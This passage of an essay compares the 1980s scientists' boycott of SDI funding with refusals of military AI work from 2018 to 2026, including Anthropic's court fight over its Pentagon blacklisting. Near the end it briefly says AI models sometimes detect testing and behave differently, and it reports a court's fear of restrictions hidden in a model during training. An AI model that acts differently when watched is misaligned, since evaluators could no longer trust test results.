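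SDIO officials became more careful about what they said about universities. In 1985 Ionson had spoken openly of the prestige that academics would bring, but a year later he said that public relations were not his job. When he left in April 1988 to start a research company, he told Charles that he had more respect for academics than his opponents did. But there is no record of SDIO promising to stop using universities' names, and it still officially justified IST partly as a way to bring academics into SDI research. University presidents had also complained before many people had signed the pledge. The claim that the boycott changed SDIO's practice is therefore unsupported.

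Nadis concluded that the boycott had clearly had an impact and was one of several "crippling blows" to SDI's credibility, but that its impact was difficult and perhaps impossible to measure. His caution about measurement is sounder than his claim of a clear impact. Apart from Abrahamson, most of the people he quoted in support of that claim were organisers, unnamed aides or a lobbyist for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He also cited Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, who said that SDI was "in real trouble", but Perle was talking about Congress's budget cuts and limits on testing, not the boycott.

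Nadis compared the boycott with a 1957 declaration in which 18 leading West German nuclear scientists refused to help make nuclear weapons, and he credited them with killing a government project. The precedent is doubtful because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture such weapons. Even if the declaration had some influence, these scientists would have been much harder to replace than American professors with small SDI grants.

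### Requests and appropriations

The budget figures come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, an official table that covers only Defense Department money. Physics Today listed the missile defence requests the Pentagon had planned before Reagan's speech. It also gave more exact figures for 1985 to 1987, which are the basis for those years' percentages. All amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

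| Fiscal year | Planned before the speech | Requested for SDI | Granted | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 21% |
| 1986 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 1987 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | – | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1991 | – | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 1992 | – | 5.2 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 1993 | – | 5.4 | 3.8 | 30% |

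The figures for 1989 and 1990 are less certain than the rest. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) reports that Congress refused 29% on average and never less than 20%, so GAO must have used different figures for those two years.

Congress gave SDI more money every year until at least fiscal 1989, though critics often spoke of cuts. Each year it refused part of the increase that the administration wanted. These refusals had a large effect by 1989, when SDIO was receiving only about $700 million more than the Pentagon, before Reagan's speech, had expected to request for missile defence.

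Congress had already refused 21% of the first SDI budget request before anyone circulated the pledge. The first budget the national campaign could have influenced much was fiscal 1987's, which Congress passed in October 1986. If Congress had refused the same share of the request as the year before, SDIO would have received about $350 million more. That is a rough upper limit on the boycott's effect that year, and it assumes that nothing else had made Congress less generous. The two chambers were bargaining over a larger sum, since the House had voted to authorise $2.9 billion for that year and the Senate $3.9 billion.

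Kogut's hope that the pledge would slow SDI's growth was therefore not absurd. The boycott plausibly contributed to the smaller increases, but there is no basis for estimating its contribution in dollars. Congress refused the largest share of SDI's budget request in fiscal 1991, when the campaign had been quiet for years.

### Deficits, costs and arms control

GAO attributed the yearly gap between requests and appropriations to disagreements between the administration and Congress over "policy, program goals, and affordability". It also blamed the administration for repeatedly planning on more money than Congress was likely to provide. Scientists' objections could have affected the disputes over policy and goals, but had little to do with affordability.

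Congress was trying to reduce a large federal deficit, and the cuts reached even military research it supported. In 1986 it created a Pentagon programme for university equipment, training and research, and added $75 million to the $25 million the Pentagon had requested. The Gramm-Rudman law, which required cuts when the deficit was too large, then reduced the total by only 10%, to $90 million, according to The Scientist's *DoD Research Grants Face Uncertain Future*. The law therefore explains some of SDI's losses but hardly all of them.

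SDI was also expensive. In July 1986 two defence analysts estimated that even the simplest of four possible systems, using only ground-based interceptors, would cost $150 billion to buy and $9 billion a year to run. The most advanced would cost at least $630 billion over ten years. SDI officials told senators that they might need 2,000 space shuttle flights to put a system in orbit. NASA, whose shuttles were not flying at the time, hoped eventually to make 16 flights a year, a rate at which the job would have taken 125 years. A senator could conclude from these figures alone that SDI needed less money for the moment, regardless of how many physicists had signed a pledge.

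Arms control gave people reasons both to fund SDI and to restrict it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. People who thought fear of SDI had persuaded the Soviet Union to negotiate had a reason to keep funding SDI, even if they doubted it would work. Others wanted to protect the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and by late 1987 Congress was pressing for restrictions on tests as well as a smaller budget. Avowed opponents of SDI had also defeated some of its supporters in Congress in the November 1986 elections. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, thought SDI was losing momentum mainly for political reasons, although he also mentioned technology, strategy and money.

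### The physicists' study of beam weapons

Scientists also influenced the debate through an American Physical Society study unrelated to the boycott. The Society's council authorised it in November 1983, a year and a half before the pledge. Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the study and thought it might help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", but it had the opposite result.

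The study group's chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Officials gave the group secret information about the beam weapons that SDIO was developing. Such a weapon has to damage a missile from a great distance during the few minutes of the missile's boost phase. Whether it can depends largely on its brightness, which measures how much power the beam carries and how little it spreads. A beam has to be four times as bright to do the same damage in the same time from twice as far away.

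The physicists concluded that defending the whole country with beam weapons would require beams "orders of magnitude" brighter, meaning at least a hundred times brighter, than existing devices could produce. They also concluded that it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack, as the chairmen recalled in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). This judgement was more cautious than the pledge's flat statement that a shield was not feasible, and the group supported it with more than 400 pages of analysis.

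Because the group had used secret information, SDIO had to approve the text. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) describes seven months of negotiation. The physicists submitted what they thought was an unclassified report in September 1986. In December SDIO told them that about half of it was classified. They rewrote those parts, often substituting their own calculations or published sources, and waited while lawyers and officials in several departments read the report. In March 1987 they received a version with so many deletions that they refused to accept it, and Patel negotiated to restore some of the deleted material. The Society released the report on 23 April.

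Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos laboratory published a 70-page response in May. SDIO's beam weapons office distributed the report with its own replies and wrote in SDIO's *Selected Material Concerning Directed Energy Weapons* that it supported "informed, vigorous debate". The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* called the work "basically good physics--as far as it goes", but argued that some devices were improving faster than the physicists expected. It also pointed out that they had not studied weapons that destroy a missile by hitting it. This objection mattered more because SDIO had by then decided to rely on such weapons in the first system it planned to deploy.

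The study also came too late to have caused the first large cuts to beam weapons. Congress passed the SDI budget for fiscal 1987 six months before the study appeared, and nearly half of the money it withheld came out of beam weapons, according to GAO. The study may have made it harder to restore the money. In 1991 SDIO cancelled Starlab, an experiment in aiming beams at missiles, after spending $600 million on it, but GAO attributed the cancellation to that year's smaller appropriation.

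The boycott's organisers had mixed science with politics, but the members of the study group tried to keep the two apart. On 24 April the Society's council issued a statement that criticised SDI and included a selection of the group's findings. The members objected in an open letter, which Physics Today printed in *The APS Council and the DEW study* (1987), because they feared that readers would confuse the council's opinions with their results. Slayton argues in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that experts gained authority in the SDI debate by making predictions using their disciplines' accepted mathematical rules. If she is right, a few physicists with calculations could have been more convincing than thousands of people with a petition. Computer scientists had no comparable way to calculate whether the software would work.

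### The end of Star Wars

Congress cut the SDI budget request for fiscal 1991 by 36%, after the Berlin Wall had fallen and the prospect of a massive Soviet attack had faded. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush changed SDI's purpose from helping to deter such an attack to protecting the United States, its forces abroad and its allies against accidental launches and small attacks from any country. The pledge's signers had said little about either danger. They had warned mainly of an arms race with the Soviet Union, which dissolved at the end of 1991.

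The change revived the programme for a time. In December 1991 Congress passed a law calling for early deployment of defences against shorter-range missiles and for a first site to protect the United States. Congress and a president had agreed to prepare to deploy a missile defence for the first time since Reagan's speech. Appropriations rose to $4.1 billion for fiscal 1992 before falling again. But Congress kept space-based interceptors out of the initial system.

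On 13 May 1993 President Clinton's secretary of defense, Les Aspin, renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and announced "the end of the Star Wars era". He made defences against shorter-range missiles the first priority and cut the Bush administration's request for fiscal 1994 from $6.4 billion to $3.8 billion. Congress gave $2.8 billion, still twice what SDI had received in its first full year. By then the government had spent $30.4 billion on the programme, including work by the Department of Energy.

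Aspin said the old plan for defences in space was meant for "a threat that has receded". The idea that the boycott ended SDI is therefore unsupported. At most, the signers helped limit the programme's growth until the Cold War ended, and even that is uncertain.

### What signers lost and gained

The clearest case of retaliation took place at the University of Illinois, where the Army had a construction research laboratory. In 1985 the laboratory's director, Colonel Paul Theuer, reacted to the pledge's success by ordering his staff to end all projects and official relationships with people who had dissociated themselves from SDI. He wrote that the laboratory was part of the executive branch and had "to support the President". After heavy criticism he withdrew the order and said he had relied on incomplete newspaper reports. The episode shows that signers had reason to worry about losing other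 military funding, and that publicity could protect them.

Some researchers gave up more than the pledge required. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, had used Air Force money for 20 years to work on optical computing, which uses light to process information. He left the subject because the military's interest had made it too political, and concentrated on medical imaging. He could have kept the Air Force's money and turned down only SDI's, but chose not to draw "a fine line". Andy Ruina, an engineer at Cornell, took no defence money at all and thought this might have severe consequences for his career. No one seems to have surveyed the signers on how common such losses were.

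Few professors who signed the pledge risked as much as Richard Ruquist, who gave up a job in industry. He had worked on missile defence since 1966 and had long hoped that it would get rid of nuclear weapons. In 1986 his own calculations persuaded him that a defence would be inherently vulnerable. He stayed at his company while SDI was still long-term research, but decided to leave when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger proposed deploying a system within five to ten years. Ruquist wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that he resigned in February 1987 so that he could criticise SDI in public, and that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

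Signers also benefited from the discussions that the boycott started. Wright recalled that for weeks people in Cornell's computer room talked about Star Wars, including its politics. Some graduate students at Cornell formed a group to discuss whether they could have scientific careers without working for the military. Another new group told graduating engineers about the companies that were interviewing them. At MIT, James Melcher, who had distributed the pledge in the engineering departments, found that engineers avoided the subject as people avoid things that disgust them.

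Universities changed less. In October 1985 a large majority of the faculty at Tufts University voted that SDI research should not take place on campus. The vote was not binding, and administrators declined to follow it because they did not prohibit any faculty research. A year later the faculty settled for a published list of research projects that would identify those with SDI funding. The list had appeared once by early 1988. This fits Slayton's view, in *Discursive Choices*, that the boycotters stayed in line with existing institutions.

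The boycott's best-documented effect on other scientists was a second pledge. In autumn 1987, biologists and chemists began promising not to knowingly take part in research or teaching that would further the development of chemical or biological weapons. Leonard Minsky, who led one of the pledge's two sponsoring organisations, said that the success of the SDI boycott had inspired the pledge, and he had discussed the idea with the boycott's organisers. Unlike the SDI pledge, which applied to any work funded by SDI, the new pledge applied to weapons work regardless of who funded it. It gathered several hundred signatures in its first two months.

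## Refusing defence money in AI, 2018 to 2026

The SDI boycott never won a promise from SDIO. In 2018, two protests against military AI each won a promise within about two months, but from institutions that needed the protesters. By 2026 the Defense Department itself was involved in the dispute, and it blacklisted a company that would not drop its limits on military use.

### KAIST and Project Maven

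KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a military AI research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems in February 2018. That April, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries. They announced that they would not collaborate with any part of the university until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president replied almost immediately that the university had no such plans, and the researchers ended the boycott within a week. The centre stayed open and outsiders had no way to inspect its projects, so it is hard to tell whether the promise changed any research.

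The same month, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. They asked the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. In early June Google announced that it would let the contract expire. It then published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. This was a narrower promise than the employees had asked for, and Google withdrew it in February 2025. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work on Maven, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

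Both protests put pressure on an institution that depended on the protesters. KAIST wanted foreign collaborators, and Google needed engineers its rivals were eager to hire. Haydn Belfield, who surveyed activism by AI researchers in 2020, credited much of its success to high demand for scarce talent. This demand gave employees power over Google but much less over the Pentagon, which could find another company.

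### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, restricted military use of the model but did not boycott the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

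Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. His main argument against surveillance was that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model could remove the first objection but would probably strengthen the second, because it would be better at surveillance.

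Officials objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do, arguing that such decisions belonged to the president and his appointees. They also worried that a commander in battle could hardly wait for the company to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the under-secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave the company three days to agree.

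Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it and said he was designating it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The government had previously applied it only to foreign companies, Nolan wrote. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

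Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She struck down the designation under one law and blocked the wider bans. She noted that Michael had continued to negotiate after the formal designation, writing to Amodei that "we are very close here". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

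The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but does not restore the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Anthropic might not regain the contract even if it wins. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and by June officials had finished about two-thirds of the move to other systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

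In court, Anthropic's technical argument worked against it. Amodei had cited Claude's unreliability as a reason not to use it in autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They thought this could justify excluding a supplier the government did not trust.

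Lin had considered the same worry and found little evidence for it. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down once the department has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test every new version before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. These facts largely answer the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a war, but less so the fear that its engineers might build in a restriction during training, because testers could miss it.

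In 1986 Donald Hicks, who held the Pentagon post that Michael held forty years later, threatened critics' funding but made no formal rule. Michael put a similar complaint into the official memo justifying the designation, writing that Anthropic had become riskier partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic now argues that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that a defence bill before Congress in July would have barred officials from applying the label to a domestic company for declining contract terms.

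### What AI company employees did

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. It had said that it shared Anthropic's limits and had proposed that researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models and advise the government on risks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Nolan wrote that OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected, and Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

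Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile begun to sign an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and eventually nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 or so signers worked at Google. About half of the signers had given their names. In a separate letter, more than 100 of Google's AI employees asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind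 and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Google had promised these limits and more in 2018 but withdrew the promise in 2025.

In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

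Most of the others asked their employers to refuse but did not promise to refuse anything themselves. Like the laboratory staff of 1986, they might have had to leave their jobs if they had refused the work. The letter did not prevent OpenAI's deal, but it showed that Anthropic's view had support among its competitors' staff, though a thousand people are a small fraction of Google's and OpenAI's employees.

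### Defence grants for basic research

Academics usually encounter the Defense Department through calls for grant proposals, not contracts for finished products. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examined these calls. Lucy Suchman helped found CPSR and co-wrote its critique of Strategic Computing 40 years earlier.

The three researchers started with 46,175 documents from the federal government's grants website and found 9,292 from the Defense Department. They kept the 7,187 that were PDFs, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They made these searchable, used software to identify calls that recurred from year to year, and sorted passages into 40 topics. Then they closely read calls from three long-running basic research programmes, along with a selection of DARPA's calls that mentioned AI.

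Widder and colleagues found that officials often directed "basic" research towards war. A 2024 call for a faculty fellowship defined basic research as work without specific applications in mind, then required proposals to be "related to long-term national security needs". An Army call for research on laser sensing gave "field artillery targeting" as a possible use. A third call, also for basic research, concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Widder and colleagues conclude that calling such research "basic" makes it easier for academics to avoid moral questions about how the military might use their work.

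They also noticed a recurring argument, which they call "one small problem". Officials praised a technique, admitted that it did not yet work under realistic conditions, and asked for research to fix it. In the 2017 and 2018 calls, officials were sceptical of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models. In one call they referred to its "crippling fragility", and in several they told applicants not to use it. By 2021, officials predicted in another call that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, while admitting that deep learning came with few guarantees about its behaviour.

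This is good evidence of what officials wanted, but the researchers chose documents to interpret and did not try to measure how common each pattern was. They also studied calls for proposals, not the research that followed. A mathematician might add a sentence about national security to an application and then do the same research as before. SDI's critics had the opposite complaint about IST, which labelled university work as advanced development. In both periods the label was a poor guide to the research, so a researcher would do better to ask who will use the results and for what.

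The study also shows that researchers who depend to some extent on defence money can still criticise it. Widder and Sireesh Gururaja both had ties to Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. Gururaja acknowledged in the paper that military money partly supported his work.

### Comparing the refusals

The table compares the SDI pledge with the three later cases on the points that did most to determine what a refusal could achieve.

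| | SDI pledge | KAIST | Project Maven | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the refusers opposed | One programme | One research centre | One contract, then all work on weapons | Two uses of Claude |
| How easily others could replace them | Easily | With difficulty, as foreign collaborators | Easily for the Pentagon, less so for Google | Within hours on paper, but the change took many months |
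| Whether the other side needed their good name | Yes, to impress Congress | Yes, for its international standing | Google needed its staff's goodwill | Apparently not |
| Whether the objection was technical and checkable | Partly | Mostly moral | Mostly moral | Partly for weapons, little for surveillance |
| Who else could pay | Civilian agencies and other military offices | They gave up no grants | Google's other customers | Commercial customers |

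An AI safety researcher deciding whether to take defence money today is usually deciding about a whole department rather than a single programme. Refusing all defence money means giving up more than signers of the SDI pledge did, and it needs a broader justification, since the same department funds missile defence, medical research and studies of its own mistakes. Golden Dome is closer to the original case because a researcher can refuse to work on it without refusing all other defence money.

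Ordinary AI engineers are probably easy for the Pentagon to replace. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a thesis that drew on surveys and interviews, found that AI companies saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracts. Specialists in testing AI systems for rare and dangerous failures are much scarcer. Their refusal could delay a project or lower its quality, but someone worried about unreliable weapons would want to protect that quality.

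The legitimacy argument depends on an undecided audience. SDIO had one in Congress, but Hegseth needed no one's endorsement to use a product the military already had. A sponsor may still want a safety researcher's name, because the purpose of a safety evaluation is to establish whether people can rely on a system, whereas growing crystals for SDI did not imply that the defence would work. Officials can cite a favourable result, or merely the fact that a respected group did the testing.

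AI safety researchers also have more alternatives to defence money than most computer scientists had in 1985. AI companies, charitable foundations and civilian bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute all pay for safety research. But few of these funders are neutral, and a researcher who turns down the Pentagon and takes money from an AI company may still be working for one of the Pentagon's suppliers.

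### How much of Parnas's argument applies to AI

AI safety writers seem to have made little use of the SDI debate. Parnas himself, however, warned in a 2017 essay on the real risks of artificial intelligence that programs built on rules of thumb could seem intelligent and still be too unreliable to accept. His case against SDI, that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the software before its first real battle, applies much better to some military uses of AI than to others.

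The part about the enemy applies almost unchanged, since an opponent can study a model, invent situations its designers never considered and feed it false information. Parnas's point about discontinuity also holds. According to one of the calls that Widder and colleagues read, "minute perturbations" could easily defeat deep learning, so a model that identifies one image correctly may fail on another that looks the same to a person. If thousands of units use copies of one model, they share its faults, much as the battle groups proposed for SDI might all have fired at the same decoy.

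Other parts apply less well. SDI's software would have had no real use before a nuclear war, but soldiers and analysts use many AI tools every day, often have time to check what a tool recommends, and can report mistakes. Testing is also far easier. Showing that SDI's software was reliable would have taken roughly 3,000 realistic battles, and nobody could stage even one. A team could run 3,000 cases through a language model in an afternoon. An installed model stays the same until someone replaces it, so the military would be using the model that the team tested, though any replacement would need testing again.

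Tests that are easy to run help only if they resemble actual use. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 cases of the kinds its testers anticipated and once in five cases of kinds they did not. If unanticipated cases make up 5% of its work in peacetime, it fails about once in 90 cases overall. If an enemy raises their share to half, it fails about once in ten, even though the testers' figure is still correct for the cases they tried. Parnas did not have to consider a further difficulty with AI models, which sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

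Parnas's strong conclusion is therefore most convincing for an AI system that would first face its real task in a major war, with no time for anyone to correct it. For a tool in daily use, the evidence supports something more like Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons, that the technology is not reliable enough yet. That claim is easier to check than the claim that nobody will ever be able to trust the technology. It is also a weaker basis for refusing, because a researcher who objects only to unreliability has to reconsider when the next model does better. The objection to mass surveillance does not depend on reliability, but an expert on AI reliability has no special authority on how much a government should know about its citizens.

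### A grant to test a military decision aid

Suppose the Defense Department offers a university group a three-year grant to test a decision aid. The aid processes incoming reports, estimates which ones indicate an attack and ranks possible responses for an officer, who decides. The researchers would measure how often the aid is wrong and whether it warns the officer when its output is uncertain.

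The best reason to accept is that the department will probably use such aids anyway, and good testers might find a fatal error before the enemy does. For example, a tester who had run a Patriot battery for several days might have found its clock error in peacetime. Refusing also carries a greater risk here than it did for most SDI research, because officers may trust an aid they should not if a weaker tester takes over the grant, whereas a weaker physicist taking over a study of crystals would slow science a little.

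Accepting could also give the researchers knowledge they can't get from outside. Parnas's seat on SDIO's panel gave him a reason to write his essays and made people want to read them. But how much access researchers get depends on the job. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude and still could not see what officers asked it. A group that tested the aid with its intended users would learn much more than a company that only sold it.

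But making the aid more reliable would also make the department more willing to use it. In a 2022 call for research on more trustworthy AI, DARPA described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". If the researchers think that no machine should advise on such decisions, better testing will bring about what they oppose. Someone with that objection should refuse the money on any terms and say that the reason is moral, so that officials do not mistake it for a technical problem they can pay to solve.

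A slower danger is that the researchers come to depend on the grant. By the third year it may be paying several students and a laboratory manager, and a harsh report could endanger its renewal. The researchers might then soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to. The Anthropic case gives them more reason to worry about criticising the government publicly, although a university group has less to lose than a company whose other customers also do business with the Pentagon. Such a group could, at least in Lin's court, cite a ruling that the government may not punish its critics in this way.

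Researchers whose only concern is reliability have a stronger case for accepting the money, provided they can publish the failures they find. If they can't, the department could use their name while keeping their doubts secret, which would combine the legitimacy problem with the silence that Parnas condemned. They should also be free to design their own tests, preferably with people who did not help build the aid, and to state publicly which uses their results do not cover. Before starting, they should agree with the department on how many errors would be too many, so that officials can't decide after seeing the results that any number was acceptable.

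A well-known group has the best chance of getting such terms, because its approval is worth more. Its refusal would also attract more attention. A little-known researcher has less influence either way, and might reasonably give more weight to their career and independence.

The American Physical Society's study of beam weapons is a closer precedent for this offer than the campus pledge. Its members saw secret information but worked for the society rather than SDIO, so they could reject a heavily cut version of their report and hold out for a better one. A testing group could ask for the same arrangement, with the Defense Department providing access to the aid and a foundation or civilian agency paying for the work. The department could still delay publication on secrecy grounds, as SDIO did for seven months, but it could not threaten the researchers' funding.
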